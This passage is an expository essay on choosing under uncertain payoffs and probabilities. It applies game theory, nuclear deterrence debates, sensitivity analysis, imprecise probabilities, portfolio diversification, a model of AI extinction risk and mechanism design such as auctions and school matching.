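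For two shopkeepers who expect to trade every week for years, d is clearly above 0.5, and an analyst doesn't have to decide whether it is 0.7 or 0.9. For two tourists who will probably never meet again, d is clearly below 0.5. The threshold does depend on the sizes of the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4, the threshold falls to 1/3, and if it is 9, the threshold rises to 3/4. An analyst who knows only that this payoff is between 4 and 9 can still conclude that cooperation is stable when d is above 3/4 and unstable when d is below 1/3, and needs a better estimate only when d is in between.

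The threshold also depends on how the players punish defection. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and game theorist, developed a more forgiving strategy called tit for tat, which Erika Simpson says won two computer tournaments. A player using it cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. An opponent can exploit this by alternately defecting and cooperating, which yields 5 and 0 in turn. With the original payoffs, alternating does better than steady cooperation unless d is at least 2/3.

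Even above the threshold, cooperation may never begin, because "always defect" is an equilibrium at every value of d. Rapoport had pairs of students play for money, and D. W. Harding described the results in The New York Review of Books in 1970. After 300 rounds, more than half of the male pairs had settled into steady cooperation, while women cooperated less. Some players kept cooperating even though their opponents defected every time. These "martyrs" failed to convert their opponents about two and a half times as often as they succeeded, perhaps because the opponents had nothing to fear from defecting.

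The calculation assumes that the players never know which round will be the last. If both know that they will stop after round 300, the dominance argument applies to that round, so both defect in it. Defecting in round 299 then can't lose either player any later cooperation, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation is not an equilibrium even when d is 0.99.

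### When one ranking is wrong

Suppose that defecting against a cooperator pays 2 instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player now prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. If Column cooperates with probability p, Row expects 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from defecting, so she should cooperate if p is above 1/2. A player who mistakes this game for a Prisoner's Dilemma will defect even against a partner who is certain to cooperate. If both make this mistake, they get 1 each instead of 3.

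Ranking two outcomes in the wrong order does little harm to the person who makes the mistake if the outcomes are nearly equal. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator gives Row 2.9, just below the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation. She should then cooperate only if she is at least 91 per cent sure that Column will cooperate, so with an ordinary degree of doubt she should defect, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If she is completely sure that he will cooperate and wrongly defects, she loses only 0.1.

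A ranking of the outcomes can be enough to find a game's equilibria, but a player who is unsure what the other will do also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen rewrite the two hunters' game so that a share of the deer is worth 100, a hare 99 and an empty bag 1. They count it as the same game as the version with 2, 1 and 0 because the order has not changed, and both versions have the same two equilibria. But a hunter should now go for the deer only if the chance that her partner will do so is above 98/99, or about 99 per cent, instead of one half.

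### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose each gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −C, where C is greater than 1.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row drives straight | 1, −1 | −C, −C |

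Some conclusions need only a ranking of the outcomes. In the game of chicken, neither option dominates, and there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers to be the one who goes straight, and she can bring this about by making herself unable to swerve. If Row throws her steering wheel out of the window where Column can see it, Column does best to swerve, because his payoff from swerving (−1) is better than his payoff from crashing (−C), whether C is 2 or 2 million.

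The probability of a crash, however, depends entirely on C. Chicken has a third equilibrium in which both drivers use a mixed strategy, which is a plan to choose at random, for instance by rolling dice. Suppose Column drives straight with probability q. Row then expects −q from swerving and (1 − q) − qC from driving straight. She is willing to do either only if these are equal, which happens when q = 1/C. The same holds for Column, so each drives straight with probability 1/C and they crash with probability 1/C².

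| Cost of a crash (C) | Chance that a given driver goes straight | Chance of a crash | Chance of at least one crash in 40 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.004% |

An analyst who knows only the ranking knows only that C is greater than 1, which is consistent with any crash probability between 0 and 100 per cent. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain that the value of a mixed strategy is an average of payoffs, so it requires cardinal information. A tenfold error in C produces a hundredfold error in the crash probability.

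Even with the right C, 1/C² may be a poor forecast. In this equilibrium each driver does equally well whether she swerves or goes straight, so she has no reason to mix the two in the equilibrium proportions. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen quote, called this feature of mixed equilibria "intuitively problematic". It is also hard to believe that real drivers would react to a change in C as the equilibrium implies. If a crash becomes ten times worse for Row only, so that her C rises from 10 to 100, she still goes straight 10 per cent of the time, while Column cuts his rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

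### Nuclear deterrence

Cold War strategists argued from both rankings and magnitudes, often about the same decisions. According to Field, von Neumann saw the US-Soviet confrontation as a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with a nuclear first strike as defection. He concluded that the only defensible policy was to attack immediately. Because his argument used only rankings, its conclusion did not depend on the military balance. Field says advocates of a first strike argued that a stronger country should destroy its enemy's forces while it could, and that a weaker one should use its weapons before it lost them. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered such a war, but neither was willing to approve an unprovoked surprise attack.

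Field thinks that rational, selfish governments would have attacked, and that deterrence worked because people are not entirely rational and selfish. But this follows only if von Neumann ranked the outcomes correctly. A government that cares only about its own citizens may still prefer peace to a successful first strike if a few surviving enemy missiles could destroy its cities. If both governments have that preference and also dread being attacked first, they are in a Stag Hunt, and each should wait as long as it is confident enough that the other will too.

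Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked out how confident. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a Soviet government choosing between waiting and striking. Its choice depends on the utilities of peace, of striking first and of suffering an American first strike, and on how likely it thinks an American strike is. It prefers to wait if that probability is below a threshold that Ellsberg called the critical risk:

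critical risk = (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first)

Suppose peace is worth 100 to the Soviet government and being struck first is worth 0. If striking first is worth 20, because American forces would retaliate heavily, the critical risk is 80 per cent. If those forces are so vulnerable that striking first is worth 90, the critical risk is 10 per cent, and an ambiguous radar signal might be enough to start a war.

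Ellsberg used the formula to criticise a plan to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. He accepted that any additional missiles would make a Soviet attack less attractive, but thought the effect would be small because the Soviet Union could easily destroy these in a surprise attack. The missiles would do far more damage if the United States fired first, so they would make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet government. If they lower the value to it of striking first from 20 to 18 and of being struck first from 0 to −64, the critical risk falls from 80 per cent to (100 − 18)/(100 + 64), or 50 per cent. The missiles would also give the United States more reason to attack, and Soviet leaders who saw this might think an attack more likely. Ellsberg preferred submarines and other forces that could survive an attack without adding much to American power to strike first.

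The critical risk falls whenever the drop in the value of striking first, divided by the drop in the value of being struck, is less than the original critical risk. In the example, the ratio is 2/64, or about 0.03, and the original critical risk is 0.8. Ellsberg's estimate of either effect could be off by a factor of several, and the missiles would still make deterrence less reliable.

He did not claim the formula would show how likely war was. American estimates could be badly wrong, the payoffs could change, and Soviet behaviour could be impulsive or the work of subordinates acting without orders. So he also wanted the gap between the values of waiting and striking to be large enough that only a large error or change could close it. He called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and complained that officials who rejected such frameworks as too simple then relied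 on cruder ones they never wrote down.

The economist Thomas Schelling was mainly interested in commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). The review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* retells one of his cases as a story about two people in rough country who will share a prize if they meet. One announces that his radio can transmit but not receive, and stays on his hill. The other cannot argue with him, so she hikes for two days to reach him, and later learns that he broke the radio on purpose. The trick works if she prefers the walk and her share of the prize to no prize, so nobody has to measure how much she dislikes walking.

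Nuclear threats were a harder case because carrying them out would be a disaster for both sides. The India Forum (2025) explains that the American threat of a massive first strike lost credibility as the Soviet Union developed nuclear forces. Schelling proposed an answer in a confidential 1959 RAND paper, "The threat that leaves something to chance". Even if nobody would believe a government's threat to start a nuclear war deliberately, the government can still take steps that might lead to one by accident, and leave the other side to decide whether to back down.

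How much risk of war a government should accept depends on the size of the payoffs. In Chicken, suppose a government gets −1 if it backs down. If it stands firm, it gets −C with probability r, because war breaks out, and +1 otherwise. Standing firm is better if r is below 2/(C + 1), which is about 18 per cent if C is 10 but only 2 per cent if C is 100. The ranking of the payoffs shows only that some risk would be small enough to accept, and even this assumes the continuity axiom.

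Nobody had a reliable way to choose between those values of C. According to The India Forum, Ellsberg later recalled 600 million deaths as one of the planners' rough figures, but that figure doesn't give a value of C, which compares the harm of a war with the harm of backing down. Deciding how many weapons the United States needed was an easier problem, but according to a 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article, it still involved dozens of variables whose effects analysts could assess "only within wide ranges of probability".

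### Rapoport's criticism

Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, reports that other critics of the whole enterprise included leading game theorists, among them Oskar Morgenstern, and traditional scholars who disliked treating war as a "game". *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in *Dissent*, accused Schelling, Ellsberg and others of borrowing the authority of an academic discipline, so that a casual reader would think opponents of deterrence were biased or ignorant.

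The best-known attack was Rapoport's book *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). According to Burns's *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?* (1965), Rapoport criticised theories of rational decision, then exposed the hazards of strategic thinking, and finally pleaded for understanding between the two powers and for a way of thinking "in which conscience is central". Rapoport knew the mathematics well but did not think governments could learn from it how to act. Harding's review sets out two of his main objections.

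One objection is that the strategists chose the wrong game by treating the conflict as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other must lose. This may be roughly true of an all-out war for survival, but in peacetime both powers could gain from trade or arms control, and both would lose from a nuclear war. The other objection is moral. Rapoport thought a rationality that ignores what people feel about mass killing is fatally flawed. In *Strategy and Conscience* he compared strategy to chess, which nobody could play after coming to see the pieces as living souls. Harding also worries that once someone has turned loyalty or prestige into a number, readers may forget how rough the estimate was.

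Schelling's work is a good answer to the charge about zero-sum games, since its main subject was conflicts in which both sides can lose. In the preface to the 1980 edition, he recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy who had always thought of conflict and common interest as separate, and who learned from the book that they could be parts of a single structure. Schelling also shared some of Rapoport's doubts about formal theory. In a 1960 passage that Field quotes, he wrote that nobody can derive the principles of successful strategy "by purely analytical means", and that theorists also had to observe how people play. By 1980 he still thought that elementary theory could help people with practical problems, but he thought he had been wrong to hope that he could turn game theory towards applications.

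The moral objection is harder to answer. The mathematician Morton Davis, in an exchange of letters (Davis and Harding), replied that the theory works equally well for hostile and compassionate players, because their attitudes are already in the payoffs. Anyone who applies it must first decide "if the shoe fits". Davis is right about the mathematics, but a strategist who counts only his own country's losses has made a moral decision that readers of the payoff table may not notice. Including the enemy's dead could change the ranking the argument starts from.

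Rapoport's criticism is strongest against von Neumann's argument and against any confident figure for the risk of war. It is much weaker against Schelling's points about commitment and Ellsberg's warning about vulnerable missiles, which hold for a wide range of payoffs. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote about Schelling in War on the Rocks, thought many critics never dealt with Schelling's arguments on their own terms and failed to see that some of them supported policies the critics favoured, such as giving up the pursuit of nuclear superiority. Ellsberg's formula gives a reason for that policy, because a country's critical risk falls as its fear of being struck first grows.

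### Sensitivity analysis and its limit

Ellsberg's missile example and the repeated game both use sensitivity analysis. The analyst chooses a plausible range for each uncertain input, recalculates the answer across them, and checks whether the recommended option changes. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman recommends this method to people who reject decision theory because nobody can agree on a utility function. They can try a whole class of utility functions or compare a few plausible ones.

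The householder with the hurricane problem could do the same. Her best estimates were a 1 per cent chance of a hurricane and a loss of 0.5 points from paying the premium in a calm year. Suppose she thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2 per cent, and the loss anywhere from 0.25 to 0.85 points.

| Chance of a hurricane | Premium costs 0.25 points | Premium costs 0.5 points | Premium costs 0.85 points |
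|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Insure | Insure | Do not insure |
| 1% | Insure | Insure | Insure |
| 2% | Insure | Insure | Insure |

If she starts from her best estimates and changes one number at a time, the answer is always to insure. It changes only if the hurricane is unlikely *and* she strongly dislikes paying, so she has to vary both numbers together to discover this. The table also shows that local records are worth checking, because if they put the chance of a hurricane at 1 per cent or more, she doesn't need to know exactly how much she minds the premium. The same method shows how accurate the predictor in Newcomb's problem must be before the recommended choice changes. If the evidence leaves her with a range that crosses a threshold, she needs another rule for choosing.

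Eight cells out of nine is not strong support for insuring, because she chose the rows and columns herself and they need not be equally likely. The ranges are also estimates. One reader of Hullman's post had modelled salmon fisheries in British Columbia, and a critic told him the model was worthless because nobody could measure the fish populations. He replied that without a model the critic was making even more guesses. Another reader answered that a model with very noisy data is not much better than a vague guess and can make people overconfident. Sensitivity analysis helps with that problem only if the modeller sets ranges wide enough to reflect how little he knows.

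A more serious limit is that the analyst varies the numbers inside a model whose structure may be wrong. Suppose someone had checked von Neumann's argument by trying thousands of payoffs, all in the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A first strike would have been best every time, and the result would have looked robust only because the analyst had never questioned the order. Varying the payoffs also would not have revealed the danger that an officer might launch a missile without orders, because the table includes only the two governments' deliberate choices.

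Critics of game theory complained that small changes in its assumptions produce big changes in its conclusions. Rasmusen (1992) replied that its building blocks suit a wide variety of situations, including those in which people differ in tastes and information. An analyst can therefore try several structures as well as several sets of numbers, such as a single round and many rounds, a known and an unknown last round, or a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. She can compare only the structures that somebody has thought of, but the comparison may show which fact she most needs. In the American debate about a first strike, it would have shown that a great deal depended on whether Soviet leaders preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. The Americans needed evidence of that preference, because varying the payoffs could not reveal it.

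## Choosing when the plausible range stays wide

Sensitivity analysis settles a choice when the threshold falls outside the plausible range, or when someone can narrow the range in time. A farmer who has to plant in April cannot wait to find out whether the summer will be wet. Suppose sorghum is worth 100 to her in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one, and the reverse is true of rice. She should plant sorghum if the chance of a wet summer is below 50 per cent and rice if it is above, but her evidence only narrows that chance to between 30 and 70 per cent.

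Theorists describe beliefs like hers with imprecise probabilities, a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in one person's head, where each member holds a precise opinion that the evidence allows. The members can each calculate expected utilities but may favour different crops, so the farmer needs a rule for choosing when they disagree.

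### Three rules for one field

The farmer cannot plant both crops, because rice needs the whole field under water. But she could plant beans, which do moderately well in either kind of summer, or rent out the field for a fixed sum.

| | Dry summer | Wet summer | Expected utility at a 30% chance of wet | Expected utility at a 70% chance of wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
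| Rice | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Beans | 30 | 60 | 39 | 51 |
| Rent out | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. If she follows it, she rents out the field, because 35 is better than the 30 she might get from beans or the 0 she might get from the other crops. She only has to rank the outcomes, without knowing their probabilities. But she would still rent out the field if she knew that the chance of a dry summer was 99 per cent, even though sorghum would then have an expected utility of 99.

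Another rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Across the farmer's range, the minimum is 30 for sorghum and rice, 39 for beans and 35 for renting, so she plants beans. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a set of axioms in 1989. It also accounts for a pattern of choices that Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which implies that they think red is more likely. They would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but each time people choose the bet with the higher minimum chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow".

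The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Sorghum is best below 50 per cent and rice above it, so the farmer may plant either. Beans are never best, because even at 50 per cent their expected utility is 45, while sorghum and rice each have 50.

So each rule leads her to a different choice. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, shows such rules diverging in another numerical example. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare the last two rules with a more permissive one called maximality, under which she rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility at every probability in the set. Maximality lets her plant beans, sorghum or rice, but not rent out the field,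 because beans are better than renting throughout her range. This counts heavily against maximin, under which she would rent out the field.

Choosing the option with the highest minimum is a better rule for a cautious farmer, but the result depends on where her range ends. If she narrows the range to 45–55 per cent, the minimum is 45 for sorghum or rice and 43.5 for beans, so she should not plant beans. If she widens it to 10–90 per cent, the minimum for beans falls to 33 and she should rent. A farmer who cannot say whether the chance of rain is 45 or 55 per cent may find it just as hard to say whether her range starts at 10 or 30 per cent.

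### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person would never have such a range, because no acceptable rule connects ranges to choices. He admits that ranges look attractive at first. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems absurd to put a precise probability on the next object being toothpaste.

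Suppose a woman's probability of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and she cares only about money. Someone offers her two bets, one straight after the other, and tells her about both in advance:

- Bet A pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains.
- Bet B pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry.

If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whatever the weather. But the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50 across her range, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Under Levi's rule she may refuse A and then refuse B, and so miss a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because she would want A if her probability of rain was below 60 per cent and B if it was above 40.

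Elga considers several repairs. The woman could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to her, which is as precise as the single probability she wanted to avoid. She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects that B offers her the same money whether or not she was offered A first, so the earlier offer gives her no reason to treat B differently.

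However, in *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected utility. A woman who follows this rule and thinks ahead can see that she will accept B if she accepts A, which guarantees her $5, and refuse B if she refuses A, which leaves her with nothing. So she accepts both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not refute this rule, though he noted that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) went further and argued that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong.

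Even if Elga were right, the farmer would gain little. Elga says the same evidence may permit more than one precise probability, so the farmer could settle on 45 per cent and her neighbour on 55. They would then plant different crops, and neither would be irrational.

### Dividing money equally

If the farmer could plant half the field with sorghum and half with rice, and half a crop were worth half as much to her, she would get 50 in any weather. All three rules would allow this split. Investors can usually divide their money this way, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that equal division and other simple rules often do better than optimisation when people know the inputs poorly. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins repeats Gigerenzer's favourite story, in which Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of the best portfolio, split his own retirement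 savings 50–50.

Markowitz's method finds the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given volatility. It requires an expected return and a volatility for each asset and a correlation for each pair. For 25 assets, that is 350 numbers, none of which is needed to divide the money equally among the assets.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), compared equal division with 14 optimising models, including Markowitz's and several designed to cope with poor estimates. They used seven sets of monthly returns, among them American industries, sectors of the S&P 500 and international stock indexes. They estimated the inputs from a moving window of past returns and judged each portfolio on the returns that followed. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe investment, divided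 by volatility), the certain return that an investor would find equally good, or the amount of trading. They also calculated that, in a market like the American one, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to overtake equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, includes an example of what goes wrong. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. An investor should put half her money in each. But suppose she estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent. With equal volatilities, the method sets the holdings in proportion to each asset's estimated return minus the correlation times the other's:

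- First asset: 0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0108
- Second asset: 0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09 = −0.0091

Dividing each by their sum, 0.0017, gives 635 per cent of her money in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second. She therefore borrows more than five times her wealth in the second asset and sells it to buy the first. Her true expected return is still 8 per cent, but her volatility is now about 26 per cent instead of 20.

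An error of one point is also far smaller than the errors she should expect. If yearly returns are independent and have a volatility of 20 per cent, ten years of data give their average with a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. She would need 400 years of data to reduce that to 1 point. With errors this large, more theory can lead to worse choices. The optimal portfolio is better than an equal split if the inputs are right, but an investor who estimates them will put most money into the assets whose returns she has overestimated. Each extra asset also adds more inputs that she could estimate wrongly.

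Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the way the inputs had been chosen. In their example, cited by Collins, the S&P 500's average return over the five years before February 2009, after the financial crisis, was −5.66 per cent, while bonds had returned about 3 per cent. A model using those figures would predict that shares will keep losing money, which no sensible investor would have believed. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer records, or even rough but plausible guesses, the optimised portfolios usually did better than equal division. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, likewise found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

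The dispute continues. Bowei Li tested 13 optimising rules that were supposed to beat equal division. They did so on one popular dataset, but the result reversed across 6,000 sampled datasets. Collins, who used to tell Gigerenzer's story himself, now thinks the 500-year figure may depend on the particular model, though he also thinks nobody has clearly shown optimisation to be better. He adds that equal division also needs an input. An investor choosing among two bonds and three shares has to decide whether to split her money equally among all five, or first equally between bonds and shares.

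Kritzman and colleagues are right that bad inputs do not discredit a method, but their remedy is better inputs, and the argument for simple rules was always about people who cannot get them. The study also tested equal division in a favourable case, since the assets were broadly similar and no single mistake was fatal. A government deciding whether to allow a technology that might kill everyone cannot divide its risk in this way.

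### An acceptable risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models such a decision by asking how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that advanced AI might bring. In his simplest model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Another year is worth the risk if the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below 10, the ratio of the consumption gain to the extinction risk. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The value rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

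How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones represents by γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, each adds a quarter as much.

With γ at 1, the value of a year of life equals a constant plus the natural logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from today's 6 to the limit of 10, where society should stop using the AI, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. With γ at 2, the value is 7 times consumption, minus 1, where today's consumption counts as 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's level, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the limit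 falls to 5. Today's value is already above that, so society should not use the AI at all, at either value of γ. Jones says both yearly risks are "completely made up".

In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about the benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
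|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure γ for this purpose. Jones sets up all three versions to match the value of 6, so we cannot tell which is right from what Americans now pay for safety. Comparing richer and poorer people may help, but nobody has observed a society with 55 times the present American level of consumption. Jones leans towards values above 1, as many economists do, partly because a γ of 1 or less implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. That is a sensible reason, but it means he is choosing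 the input partly by judging the answer it gives.

He does not claim to have settled whether to stop AI, and the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on. Someone who thinks γ is at least 2 can ignore the difference between fast growth and infinite wealth, and should ask instead whether AI would halve the death rate. The decision also depends on which options are considered. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online extension of the model, adds the option of pausing first. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends a pause for some input values.

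### Whether to use estimates of the risk

Applying Jones's limits also requires an estimate of the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of the existing estimates. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk, so they have to use personal judgement. A forecaster's good record on elections does not show that she can judge the risk of catastrophes, which happen too rarely to reveal her mistakes.

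In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at about 0.4 per cent. If we use these estimates as the risk in Jones's second model, with 10 per cent growth and no gain in health, the disagreement matters when γ is 3, because the limit of 1.9 per cent lies between them. When γ is 2, both estimates are below the limit of 4.9 per cent, and the forecasters could agree to go ahead.

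In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of failure. This is good advice where such policies exist. Better protection for hospital computers, for example, is worth having at almost any estimate of the risk. But no policy on halting the most capable systems is best across the whole range. An official who allows them is acting as if the risk were below some threshold, and one who halts them as if it were above, even if neither writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still limits how officials can defend the decision. They could not honestly present 3 per cent as a finding to people whom a halt would harm and who have equally good grounds for believing 0.4 per cent.

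### Effects that nobody can estimate

The farmer could rule out a 95 per cent chance of rain, but for very distant effects people may not be able to rule out any probability. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Any act that affects who has children also affects who is alive centuries later, so the effects we can foresee may be a tiny part of the total. Lenman used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong.

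Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such cases are harmless. Someone who helps a stranger across the road has no more reason to expect a distant disaster from helping than from walking past. These possibilities cancel out, so the person can choose based on the foreseeable benefit. Greaves thought other cases were harder because there are specific reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, a donation that saves children from malaria may change a country's population, income and politics, and each change could be good or bad for later generations.

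Suppose the foreseeable benefit of the donation is 10, and its expected long-run effect could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000 given the evidence. The donor should give only if that effect is above −10, which is near the middle of the range. Maximin does not help her, because a catastrophe might eventually follow whether she gives or not. To choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility, she would have to estimate how badly the whole future might go in each case, and a small error in either estimate would outweigh the 10.

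If she keeps every option that is best under some probability, she may either give or not give. Maximality also leaves both choices open. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on an online forum, defines it as preferring one act to another only when its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that under this rule a donor may have no reason to prefer an effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. A simple rule, such as counting only the effects she can foresee, would give her an answer, but nobody can check it against the next thousand years the way investors can check equal division against next year's returns.

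In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* used Elga's argument to dismiss the worry. If the donor must have a single probability for everything, her calculation will almost always favour one act. But she should give if she puts the long-run effect at −9, and not if she puts it at −11. Her evidence cannot distinguish between two numbers so close together in a range of 2,000, and Elga's argument gives her no way to choose between them. A donor who cares only about the total consequences of her gift has to consider the distant future, unlike someone who repays a debt because she promised to.

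## Auctions, matching and patrols: rules designed around unknown values

A farmer who does not know the chance of rain has nobody to ask, but someone selling a painting can draw on what the buyers know. Each buyer knows roughly what the painting is worth to him, and the seller can set rules that give him a reason to act on that knowledge. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. The designer can leave some payoffs unspecified and rely on the players' own knowledge of them.

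### Bids in place of measurements

In a second-price auction, each buyer hands in a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this rule in 1961. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ann, meaning that $100 is the most she would pay for it. The table shows what she gains from three bids, depending on her rivals' highest bid.

| Highest rival bid | Ann bids $90 | Ann bids $100 | Ann bids $110 |
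|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $95 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $105 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| $120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $100 is at least as good as the other two bids in every row. To prove this in general, call her value v, the highest rival bid m, and any other bid she might make b.

- If b is below v, the two bids lead to different results only when m lies between them. By bidding v she then wins and gains v − m, while by bidding b she gets nothing.
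- If b is above v, the results again differ only when m lies between them. By bidding v she gets nothing, while by bidding b she wins, pays more than the painting is worth to her, and loses m − v.
- In every other case she either wins with both bids and pays m, or loses with both.

Ties do not change the conclusion. Ann's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she has no reason to bid less than the painting is worth to her. She needs no probabilities or information about her rivals. If everyone reasons as she does, the painting goes to the person who values it most, even though the seller never knew who that was. An analyst who uses lotteries to elicit utilities relies on answers about imaginary choices, whereas Ann only has to name a price, and her bid is binding.

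A seller who also wants to raise money still needs her own estimate of what the item is worth. The philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe how New Zealand sold broadcasting licences in the early 1990s by second-price auction with no minimum price. A student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing because nobody else bid. To set a sensible minimum, the government would have had to estimate what the licences were worth.

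### Matching from rankings alone

*The limits of markets and market design* (Kübler, 2023) gives school places, jobs and kidneys as examples of goods that are not sold to the highest bidder. Schools may choose by merit or social criteria, and hospitals by medical ones. The people involved can still rank their options, and in 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that requires only these rankings.

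Suppose three students are applying to three schools with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | North | South | West |
| Eli | North | West | South |
| Fay | South | North | West |
| North School | Fay | Eli | Dana |
| South School | Dana | Fay | Eli |
| West School | Dana | Eli | Fay |

Each student applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who then apply to the next school on their lists.

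1. Dana and Eli apply to North, and Fay applies to South. North keeps Eli and rejects Dana.
2. Dana applies to South, which prefers her to Fay and rejects Fay.
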